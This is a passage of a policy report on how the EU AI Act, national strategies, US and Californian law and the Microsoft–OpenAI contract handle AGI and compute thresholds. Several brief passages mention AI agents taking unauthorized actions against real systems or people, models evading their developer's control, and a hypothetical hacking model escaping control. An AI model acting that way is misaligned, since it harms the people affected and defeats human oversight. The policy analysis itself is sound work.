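An AGI made of several models and a lot of software would be harder to classify, because the Act classifies models for systemic risk one at a time. The Commission points out that the rules for models still apply when a model is part of a larger system, and that existing definitions cover AI agents. But if the general intelligence came from combining the models and software, each model might seem unremarkable when assessed alone. The Commission could still designate one of them as posing systemic risk because of its autonomy or tool use.

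#### Research before release

The definition excludes models in research and development before a company places them on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a second exclusion, for models that exist for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The drafters probably had experiments on models in mind, but a company could argue that an unreleased AGI working as an AI researcher is literally a model "used for research".

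The exclusion is narrower than it looks for a company that intends to release its model. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, however much the developer changes it afterwards. The company must notify the Commission before training if it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP, and must manage risks throughout the model's life. These duties are hard to enforce against a company that doesn't plan to release its model or hasn't decided whether to. The developer of the first AGI could be in that position during the model's early months.

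#### Use inside the developer's own company

A company can benefit from a model without selling it. Unreleased models produced several of the mathematical results of 2026, and a model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to its developer if kept secret. The feedback loop that worries the UN's scientific panel would also begin inside a company.

The Act's 97th recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

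On this reading, the rules could well cover a developer that used an unreleased AGI to write the code for a chatbot it sells in Europe. They would be harder to apply to one that used the AGI only to prove theorems.

A company could challenge this reading in court. A recital helps judges interpret an article but can't create a duty on its own. Article 3 defines making a model available as supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market", and a company that runs a model only in its California offices doesn't supply it to anyone in Europe. The Commission could reply that legislators wanted models with systemic risk always to be covered, and that rules applying only from release would miss some of the dangers of development that the Act explicitly covers. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Court of Justice would have to decide.

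### Weaknesses of a compute threshold

Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of what a model can do. Training compute was a fairly good predictor when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more data. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". It is still a practical measure, because a company can easily estimate it in advance and can't lower it by training a model to do badly on a test.

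#### Compute spent when a model runs

Computation that a model uses while answering does not count toward the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training, just under the threshold. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if a company then used the model to generate 50 trillion tokens, that would take another 10^25 FLOP. None of it would count unless the company trained a model on the output.

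More thinking time and better software can greatly change what a model achieves. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. The Commission can consider tools and autonomy when it designates a model, but the model must first come to its attention.

#### Small models that learn from large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the large model toward the small model's total. It does count the compute used to generate private training examples with the large model, but that is usually far less. A developer could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a model it kept for itself, and sell a smaller one that was almost as capable but fell below the threshold.

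#### The falling cost of a given ability

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In its example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. The average rate would give a fall of about 47-fold in 18 months.

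These are costs of running models, not of training them. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and competition on price, so the training compute needed for a given ability has probably fallen more slowly. But any steady fall eventually brings that ability under a fixed threshold. If the first model to have it used C FLOP, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time in years is

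t = log(C / 10^25) / log r

| Compute used to train the first model | If the need falls 13-fold a year | If it falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 months | 14 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11 months | 25 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 22 months | 50 months |

If the first AGI took 10^27 FLOP to train, a company might be able to build an equally capable one below the 10^25 FLOP threshold two to four years later. The threshold could therefore miss some of the most important models. Cheaper computing would also let more companies train unexceptional models above the threshold. Rebuttals can exempt these models, but they require paperwork.

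Designation is a less certain remedy for the capable ones, because high-impact capabilities are judged relative to the most advanced models. The Commission states that the level is not fixed and will change as models improve. If much stronger systems existed by the time the small AGI appeared, it might not be among "the most advanced" and could escape the stricter class, even though it could do everything the first AGI did. A moving standard makes sense for dangers that society learns to handle, but less sense for dangers such as help with biological weapons, which doesn't become harmless because a newer model offers better help. The Commission could still designate the small AGI for its impact, for example if it had a very large number of users.

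### How the Commission can adapt the rules

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could make METR's time horizons part of the assessment, for example. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three more months.

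The 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models is easier to change because it exists only in the guidelines, which the Commission can revise whenever experience or changes in technology make this necessary.

The Commission can't rewrite the definition of a general-purpose model or add duties for AGI on its own. Those changes need new legislation, which can take months even when the institutions are in a hurry. The Commission proposed the 2026 amendment in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council signed it about eight months later, on July 8, 2026.

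### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

Companies had duties under the rules for a year before the Commission could punish violations. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order a company to reduce a risk or recall a model. Lawfare notes that the AI Office's evaluations can include access to source code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

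The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, six days before these powers did. It left the definition of a general-purpose model, the 10^25 threshold and the duties in the table unchanged. Most of its delays concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The rules for these systems now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

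The change most relevant to AGI gives the AI Office new powers over complete systems. With some exceptions, it alone now supervises systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying model. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU, order access to a system and impose daily penalties until the company cooperates. Because officials can examine the whole product, this partly addresses the problem of an AGI whose abilities go beyond those of its models. But the ten duties still apply only to models. The Act sets few requirements for a complete system unless its use is high-risk, and most of the high-risk rules won't apply until at least December 2027.

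## Countries and contracts that name AGI, and those that do not

The EU AI Act is one of many official texts that do not mention AGI. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examined AI documents from eleven countries and the EU and concluded that none of them addresses AGI. This conclusion is roughly right for rules that bind AI companies, but wrong for at least one national strategy. It is also out of date for the United States, where a December 2025 law directs the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. Outside government, the term had legal force for almost seven years in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI.

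### A claim about eleven countries

The eleven countries are Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Koundouri and colleagues compared how each handles risk, transparency and auditing. They also counted how often ten keywords appear in the documents: risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, explainable and ethic. "Risk", for example, makes up 0.885% of the words in the EU AI Act.

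AGI is not one of the ten keywords, so the counts can't support the claim about it. It could easily have been included, since the counts are precise enough to register "trustworthiness" at 0.002% of the AI Act, or one word in 50,000. The only support for the claim is a statement in the paper's conclusion that the term appears in none of the laws, and the paper contains no description of how anyone checked.

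Koundouri and colleagues also concede that AGI has no consistent working definition, which makes it hard to tell whether existing policies deal with it adequately. Officials can write about the dangers of AGI under other names, as the UN's scientific panel did, so even a careful search for the term would not settle that question.

The choice of documents limits the claim further. The American ones are two memoranda from April 2025 on how federal agencies use and buy AI, so they show nothing about Congress. One of the two British documents is a bill that had only begun its passage through the House of Lords. For Japan's AI bill, the listed sources are a newspaper report and a law firm's post instead of the bill itself. The Chinese documents all come from the website of the country's internet regulator and cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and AI weather services.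 The rule on weather services would be unlikely to mention AGI even if the government wanted to build it.

The paper ends with some optimism that governments can cope with AGI, because research on AI law is growing faster than research on AGI. The team found 1,639 papers on AI law and 1,015 on AGI. This is thin evidence, since legislators may never read the papers on law and companies do much of the work towards AGI without publishing it.

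### Strategies that aim at AGI

Russia's national AI strategy contradicts the claim, although both decrees that contain it are on Koundouri and colleagues' list. President Vladimir Putin approved the strategy in 2019 in Decree 490. It discusses creating "universal (strong) artificial intelligence", which could solve varied problems, think and adapt to changing conditions as a person does. The strategy makes this an aim of basic research and mentions possible harms as well as benefits. Decree 124 amended the strategy in 2024 and added a definition of strong AI.

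This describes AGI, so the claim that the document doesn't address the subject is false, even though the letters "AGI" might not appear in an English translation. But the strategy puts no duty on a company that builds such a system, and Koundouri and colleagues list "No comprehensive AGI law" among the gaps in Russian regulation.

China is harder to classify because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to this technology's development, a good environment for innovation, and precautions against risk. Many English reports took this as a commitment to AGI, but officials could equally have meant the large language models that had just become famous.

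The Beijing city government's May 2023 measures, which have the same term in their title, seem to use it in both senses. Most of the 21 measures would help companies with computing power, training data and large models, so "general-purpose AI" fits them better. But the city also promised to explore new routes to the goal, including robots that learn through their bodies and AI inspired by the brain, which suggests that officials had more than existing chatbots in mind.

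China's binding rules on generative AI, issued in July 2023, don't depend on either meaning. They apply to services offered to the public that generate text, images, audio or video, so they cover a chatbot far below human ability but could exclude an AGI that a company used only in its own laboratory. According to Koundouri and colleagues, providers must register and follow strict content controls.

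South Korea, which isn't in the study, makes a similar division. In 2025 its science ministry was planning an AGI research program worth about a trillion won (roughly $700 million). The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, instead regulates generative AI, "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, and models trained with very large amounts of compute.

Governments name AGI, or something close to it, when they decide what research to fund, but they use other categories when they impose legal duties. A research program can pursue a goal without an exact definition, whereas a company needs to know whether a rule applies to its product.

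### An American law that names AGI

The US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 is an exception to this division because it is a binding law that names AGI. It became law on December 18, 2025, seven months after Koundouri and colleagues published their study. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, under the title *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Congress required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it.

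An earlier Senate bill, S.2604, would have called this body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", as Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, records. By December, when DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported on the compromise between the House and the Senate, the name had become "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". AGI disappeared from the title but stayed in the committee's duties, which include:

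- writing a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- analyzing technologies that "could enable" AGI, such as AI agents and computer chips modeled on the brain;
- assessing any "pursuit or development" of AGI by adversaries of the United States;
- preparing defenses against adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI.

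Congress did not define AGI. The section defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". It takes its definition of artificial intelligence from the defense act for fiscal 2019. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) identifies that definition as the first legal definition of AI introduced in Congress. The definition has five parts and covers, among other things, any system that learns from experience and improves when it receives data. A spam filter meets this definition, so the definition doesn't help decide whether a system is AGI.

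This omission matters less than it would in a rule for companies. No company gains or loses a right when AGI arrives, and the committee can begin planning without knowing exactly what counts as AGI. However, the committee could adopt a convenient definition. If it chose Legg's "full AGI", it might treat the subject as distant, whereas under the definition that Glenn's panel used, it would have to consider whether AGI was already here.

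Two of the committee's duties concern "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence" rather than AGI. They include keeping appropriate human decision-making and ensuring people can override AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) narrows these duties by paraphrasing them as duties about advanced AI and AGI. General-purpose AI is already on the market, so the law's wording requires the Pentagon to plan for human override now, whether or not it thinks AGI is close.

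Basumallik and colleagues expect the committee to be useful only if its leaders put time into it. Congress gave it no budget or staff and required it to meet once every three months, so it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. As of June 30, 2026, nothing public showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee, though the Pentagon didn't have to announce it. At least one senator, Jim Banks, had asked for a briefing on the Pentagon's plans. The unclassified part of the report must be made public, so outsiders should soon be able to see how seriously the officials took the question.

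The committee's legal authority ends on December 31, 2027, which is also the end of the period in which Legg thinks minimal AGI will probably arrive. If he is right, Congress will need to renew the committee around the time minimal AGI arrives.

### Frontier models and the most advanced models

American rules that affect AI companies use different terms. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Adams and colleagues group its definition of a frontier model with the EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose AI. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations would face the EU's stricter rules but not California's.

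SB 53 comes closer to the main worries about AGI in how it defines catastrophic risk. The definition includes the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, including a loss of control that injures or kills someone. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This requirement would apply to an AGI that such a company used only internally, while it is disputed how far the EU AI Act applies in that case.

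The federal government has relied on a looser idea, the most advanced models of the moment. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order created no licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1.

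Officials therefore didn't need a definition of AGI to take a powerful model off the market. Companies may not be able to predict such decisions, however. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still withholding details of the framework in early November.

### Whether "human control" and "superintelligence" have replaced AGI

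Other expressions became prominent in diplomacy in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the US announced talks with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

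Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, used similar words on November 30, when he warned a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

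These governments could have used a shared concept of AGI to identify what danger to prepare for and to set the point at which stronger duties begin.

The phrase "human control" conveys the danger well, in some ways better than "AGI" does. Governments that disagree about whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2050 can still agree that people should be able to stop an AI system. The principle also covers systems that fall short of AGI. A model that is excellent at hacking but has poor long-term memory could escape its developer's control without meeting any strict definition of AGI.

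An AGI could stay entirely under human control and still cause great upheaval. A company that used AGI to do most office work could put millions of people out of a job, and a government could use it to watch its citizens. A principle that humans should be in charge does not resolve these political problems, which are about who controls AI and for what purpose.

The term "superintelligence" directs attention to the most extreme case. That may suit two rivals, since neither would benefit from a system that nobody could control. But officials could spend years discussing superintelligence while a less capable AGI transformed the job market. Superintelligence is also no easier to define than AGI.

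Neither expression yet does much to establish when duties begin. Governments also mean different things by human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America, reporting on the talks, found no such agreement in any written statement. Burnham's principle covers all AI systems. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British law, so companies in Britain have no new duty for now.

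California's law suggests how human control could become legally enforceable. A state official can't easily check that humans will "always" retain control of a model, but can check whether a company reported an incident in which it lost control. But a duty to report begins only after something has gone wrong, so tests and safeguards would also have to apply beforehand.

### The contract in which AGI was worth money

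Microsoft and OpenAI went further than any of these governments by making legal rights depend on AGI. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI (2019) announced that the two companies would build a computing platform that "will scale to AGI". OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

The 36-page contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is almost identical to the one in OpenAI's Charter and has the same gaps.

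OpenAI's board would decide whether a system met the definition of AGI. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying that an AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". OpenAI said the exclusion followed from its nonprofit's mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity, which would be difficult if one company already owned the rights to it.

The arrangement also gave OpenAI a strong bargaining position. Aguilera Briones, in an audit of AGI definitions, asks who gains from a verdict and who certifies it, and here OpenAI did both. By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about OpenAI declaring AGI too early, and that this caused tension between the companies.

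#### From human work to profit

OpenAI and Microsoft later tried to make the test more concrete. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

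Profit is much easier to measure than how a machine compares with humans across most kinds of work, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A narrow system could pass the test by selling enough advertising, and an AGI could fail it if competitors offered equally good systems at low prices. The result would also have been open to dispute, because the test depended on whether the systems *could* earn the money, and someone would have had to judge that forecast.

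The profit test protected Microsoft because OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights just by announcing an impressive model. OpenAI would first have to show that the investors could get what they were owed.

#### An expert panel

The companies changed the procedure on October 28, 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's statement doesn't give the definition the panel would use, the names of its members or the way the companies would choose them.

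Verification of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive role of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in offering OpenAI's models to other developers. OpenAI would also have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and to models meant only for internal use, although that access would have ended in 2030 anyway. Its rights to other models and products now continued until 2032, even if OpenAI built an AGI.

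Suppose OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and had to give Microsoft a fifth of it. A verdict from the panel one year earlier would save OpenAI about $10 billion. Experts who disagree about what AGI means would have been deciding a very large commercial dispute. An independent panel was still a clear improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone.

The same agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. These were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of 2025. The companies thus used training compute as a measurable limit, even in a contract built around AGI.

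Their leaders had meanwhile begun to play down the term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came. That goal may be closer to what the company cares about, but it would be useless in a contract because OpenAI would define it only afterwards.

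#### Fixed dates instead of AGI

On February 27, 2026, the companies issued a joint statement saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. OpenAI (2026) published it to reassure people after announcing new funding and partners. Two months later, on April 27, they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) lists these terms:

- Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive.
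- OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, though Microsoft remains its main one.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

The payments from OpenAI are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder reports outright that it is gone. The inference is sound. The rights and payments that used to depend on AGI either have fixed end dates now or no longer exist. The table shows how the arrangement changed:

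| Terms from | Who could decide that AGI had arrived | What would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no license to the AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

With fixed dates, Microsoft knows how long it can use OpenAI's models and OpenAI knows when its payments will end, regardless of whether either company thinks the latest system is AGI. But fixed dates also weaken the protection in the original clause, which was meant to stop a single investor from controlling a technology that might transform the economy. If OpenAI builds an AGI before 2032 and sells it as a product, Microsoft will have a license to it, although competitors could have one too.

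The change came five months before OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration that AGI had arrived would have sent the question to the expert panel, with billions of dollars at stake, but after the change Brockman's statement was only an opinion, with no effect under the contract.

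## Why drafters leave the term out, and what follows for regulation

Microsoft and OpenAI replaced AGI with fixed dates, which a court can apply without deciding what AGI is. Legislators who write duties for companies want similar certainty, which helps explain why the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 rely on training compute. But the need for certainty can't explain why the Global Digital Compact leaves AGI out, since it puts no duties on companies. And the US Congress named AGI in a defense law despite the lack of a definition. Drafters rarely give their reasons, so the best evidence comes from people who have written about the choice of terms and from patterns across many policy texts.

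### Legal certainty

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists the researcher Jonas Schuett's six requirements for a legal term. The term should cover neither too much nor too little, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others add that a developer should be able to tell in advance, ideally before building a model, whether a rule will apply to it.

The term AGI does badly on several of these points. Under the ten-ability definition, a machine that could do almost any office job would fall outside the rule if it was poor at keeping a rhythm. Under the definition that Glenn's panel used, the rule might already cover today's chatbots. Developers can plan training compute in advance, but they couldn't know the result of Legg's test before training because it requires a finished system.

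A badly chosen term can defeat the purpose of a law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a weapon that would come down before completing an orbit, so the treaty's wording did not strictly cover it.

Still, lawmakers often regulate general-purpose AI without defining it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, none of which is home to a developer of frontier models. Only 42 of the documents define general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI. Of the 20 that are legally binding, 15 impose obligations without any such definition. They can do this because most of them apply to entities the law already governs, such as online platforms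 or courts. A duty that began when a company built AGI would need a definition of AGI, because no existing legal category would determine when the duty applied.

Legal certainty is therefore a good reason not to make AGI a legal trigger, but a weak reason to leave it out of a strategy or a declaration. Governments have environmental policies even though people disagree about exactly what "the environment" includes.

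### The reputation of the word

Some people who worry about AGI have avoided saying so to officials. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 forum post, advises people who want to influence government policy on extreme risks. It recommends "advanced AI" in most cases and "frontier AI" for the leading models of the moment. "AGI" puts many people off because it sounds like science fiction, and some AI ethics researchers regard it as marketing hype. One person consulted for the post dislikes the term because it sounds precise but isn't. A reader added a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who regretted the company's emphasis on AGI and called it "a confusing term".

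The Simon Institute and the Future of Life Institute also avoided the term in their submissions on the Compact that year, perhaps for similar reasons. But one forum post isn't enough to show that either group followed such advice, let alone that diplomats did.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a more developed version of the charge of hype in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, arguing that AGI is a poor goal for scientists. A familiar word makes people think they agree about what they are trying to build when they don't. A vague goal also leads to bad experiments, because researchers can present almost any result as progress if nobody has specified what would count as failure. Choosing which abilities matter is partly a question of values, but definitions of AGI often make it look purely technical. Financial interests can also determine which abilities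 count, as when OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe what they call "generality debt". Developers can point to a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. The paper recommends that researchers pursue several specific goals instead, and that people from more disciplines and communities help choose them.

This is a strong argument about research, where scientists can choose a better goal than AGI. It doesn't carry over easily to law, because legislators have to deal with companies that are trying to build AGI regardless. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that using the term lets the public debate the companies' stated aim and hold them to account for it, even if they never achieve it. Someone who distrusts AI companies therefore has a reason to use the term as well as a reason to avoid it.

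Fear of encouraging a race to build AGI is a weaker reason to leave the term out than it once was. The forum post raised the concern that drawing attention to AGI could lead more people to try to build it, but conceded that this mattered less after AI began attracting so much attention in late 2022. By 2025 Congress was asking the Pentagon to study rivals' pursuit of AGI, and South Korea was planning a research program aimed at AGI. Leaving the term out of a UN text would not have hidden the idea. But officials who discuss when AGI will arrive may still make it seem inevitable and skip the question of whether anyone should build it.

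### Dangers that come before AGI

Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities may arrive before AGI, however people define it, in areas such as cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. This has already happened in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's model of April 2026 found serious flaws in major operating systems. A rule that applied only to AGI would not have covered that model. It might never take effect at all, because people tend to stop being impressed by what machines can already do and reserve the name "real AGI" for the next step.

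This seems to be the best reason not to use AGI as a trigger, since it would hold even if everyone agreed on a definition. But it doesn't justify ignoring AGI altogether, because a country can regulate models that are good at hacking and also plan for machines that can do most jobs.

Present harms compete with AGI for officials' time, and the survey by Schwab and colleagues gives some idea of the result. Among provisions that require someone to assess large-scale risks, 21 mention fundamental rights, 21 cybersecurity, and 15 democracy or the manipulation of society. Eleven mention loss of control, 11 mention help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five mention concentration of power. One provision can mention several risks. For many governments, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is more urgent than any of these risks.

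But attention to present harms doesn't always mean neglecting future ones. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, across ten rounds of testing, in which AI agents took unauthorized actions against real systems or people. A government that investigates such incidents is dealing with a present problem and also learning about loss of control.

### Problems that nobody is responsible for

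The case for naming AGI is that a government without a word for the whole problem may assign nobody to deal with it. The dangers raised most often are people losing control of AI, machines taking over most paid work, and AI giving a few companies or governments too much power.

In the EU, the AI Office is clearly responsible for overseeing loss-of-control risks, because it supervises the companies concerned. Elsewhere the rules are scattered. The United Arab Emirates has ethics principles against AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about off switches, and India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. Schwab and colleagues found no common threshold among these texts. Only four provisions in the survey call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system, and three are from New South Wales.

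Concentrated power gets even less attention. Britain's competition authority has promised to monitor partnerships between companies that make foundation models, and no other competition authority in the survey has the task of assessing large-scale AI risks. Competition law is about markets, so it would not help much if a government used AI to entrench itself.

Responsibility for mass automation is hard to assign because no single company causes it. If 10,000 employers each replace 20 people with AI, 200,000 people lose their jobs, yet each employer may have acted lawfully and have nothing to report. The incident-reporting rules in the survey are poorly suited to this problem because each requires one organization to report on what it controls, and no institution is responsible for combining the reports. The survey did not examine labor law, however, and statistical agencies would notice a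 large rise in unemployment, though they could not prepare for it.

Naming AGI could bring these problems together under one minister or committee, as Congress tried to do for defense. But a declaration about AGI would change little unless some institution also received the power to act on it. The survey lists 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, 31 of them created for AI. Only four of the 31 have enforcement powers, and one of those exists only in a Kenyan bill. The EU gave its AI Office the power to act on loss of control without using the term AGI.

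The strongest evidence that definitions matter even to planners comes from exercises that RAND researchers ran in 2024, in which participants had to respond to the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that participants' policy recommendations "varied dramatically" with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had, but there are no figures for the size of the differences. The result suggests that officials who seem to disagree about policy may instead be making different assumptions about what AGI is or when it will arrive. Leaving the term out of a text avoids an argument about the word, but the drafters still bring those assumptions to the policy.

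### Other triggers for a rule

A legal trigger is the condition that brings a model or a company under a rule. Schwab and colleagues sorted 52 definitions of general-purpose AI and its subtypes by how they do this:

- **Description:** the rule covers any model that matches a written description.
- **Quantitative threshold:** the rule covers models above a number, such as an amount of training compute.
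- **Use:** coverage depends on what people do with the model, or where.
- **Designation:** a public authority decides that the rule applies to a particular model.
- **Type of output:** the rule covers models that produce certain content, such as text or images.

Seventeen of the 20 jurisdictions have at least one definition, and 15 of those 17 rely entirely on description, type of output, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a threshold and a power to designate models, and only South Korea adds a test based on use. The defined term is "generative AI" in 27 definitions and "general-purpose AI" in eight. More than two-thirds of the definitions don't mention generality even in the sense of being able to do a variety of tasks.

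The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to its stricter class, but the company can rebut this. Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and a model must also be among the most advanced and pose a sufficiently severe risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore presumed to belong to the EU's stricter class but can't belong to Korea's.

These counts cover what the texts say, not how they are enforced. The survey leaves out the United States, China and all military rules. The team also based its categories partly on the EU AI Act, which makes the EU's rules look more complete.

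#### One model and eight triggers

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters is excellent at breaking into computer systems but has poor long-term memory. Training it on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula, or 60% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The table adds AGI itself, dangerous abilities, and the developer's identity to the five triggers in the survey.

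| Trigger | Example | Does it catch the model? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Microsoft and OpenAI's contract until April 2026 | No, if AGI requires broad ability |
| Description | EU definition of a general-purpose model | Yes, but only for basic duties |
| Quantitative threshold | 10^25 FLOP in the EU, 10^26 in Korea | No |
| Use | Korea's rules for AI in hiring and health care | No, unless someone uses it in a listed field |
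| Designation | The European Commission's power to classify a model | Possibly, once officials know what it can do |
| Type of output | Rules for generative AI | Yes, but usually for duties about content |
| Dangerous ability | Company safety frameworks | Yes, if the company has one, it covers hacking, and the tests are good |
| Developer | A rule for every model from a leading company | Only if a leading company made it |

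Two triggers would cover the model without addressing the danger it poses. In the EU, its developer would have to document the training and publish a summary of the data, but would not have to test whether the model helps with cyberattacks. The Code of Practice requires that test only for models in the stricter class. A rule for generative AI might require a label on the model's text, but a label would not prevent the model from shutting down a hospital's computers.

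Officials could apply the full set of duties by designating the model, but they would first have to discover its ability and show that its overall capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models. This is harder to show for a model that excels at one thing.

#### Triggers based on ability

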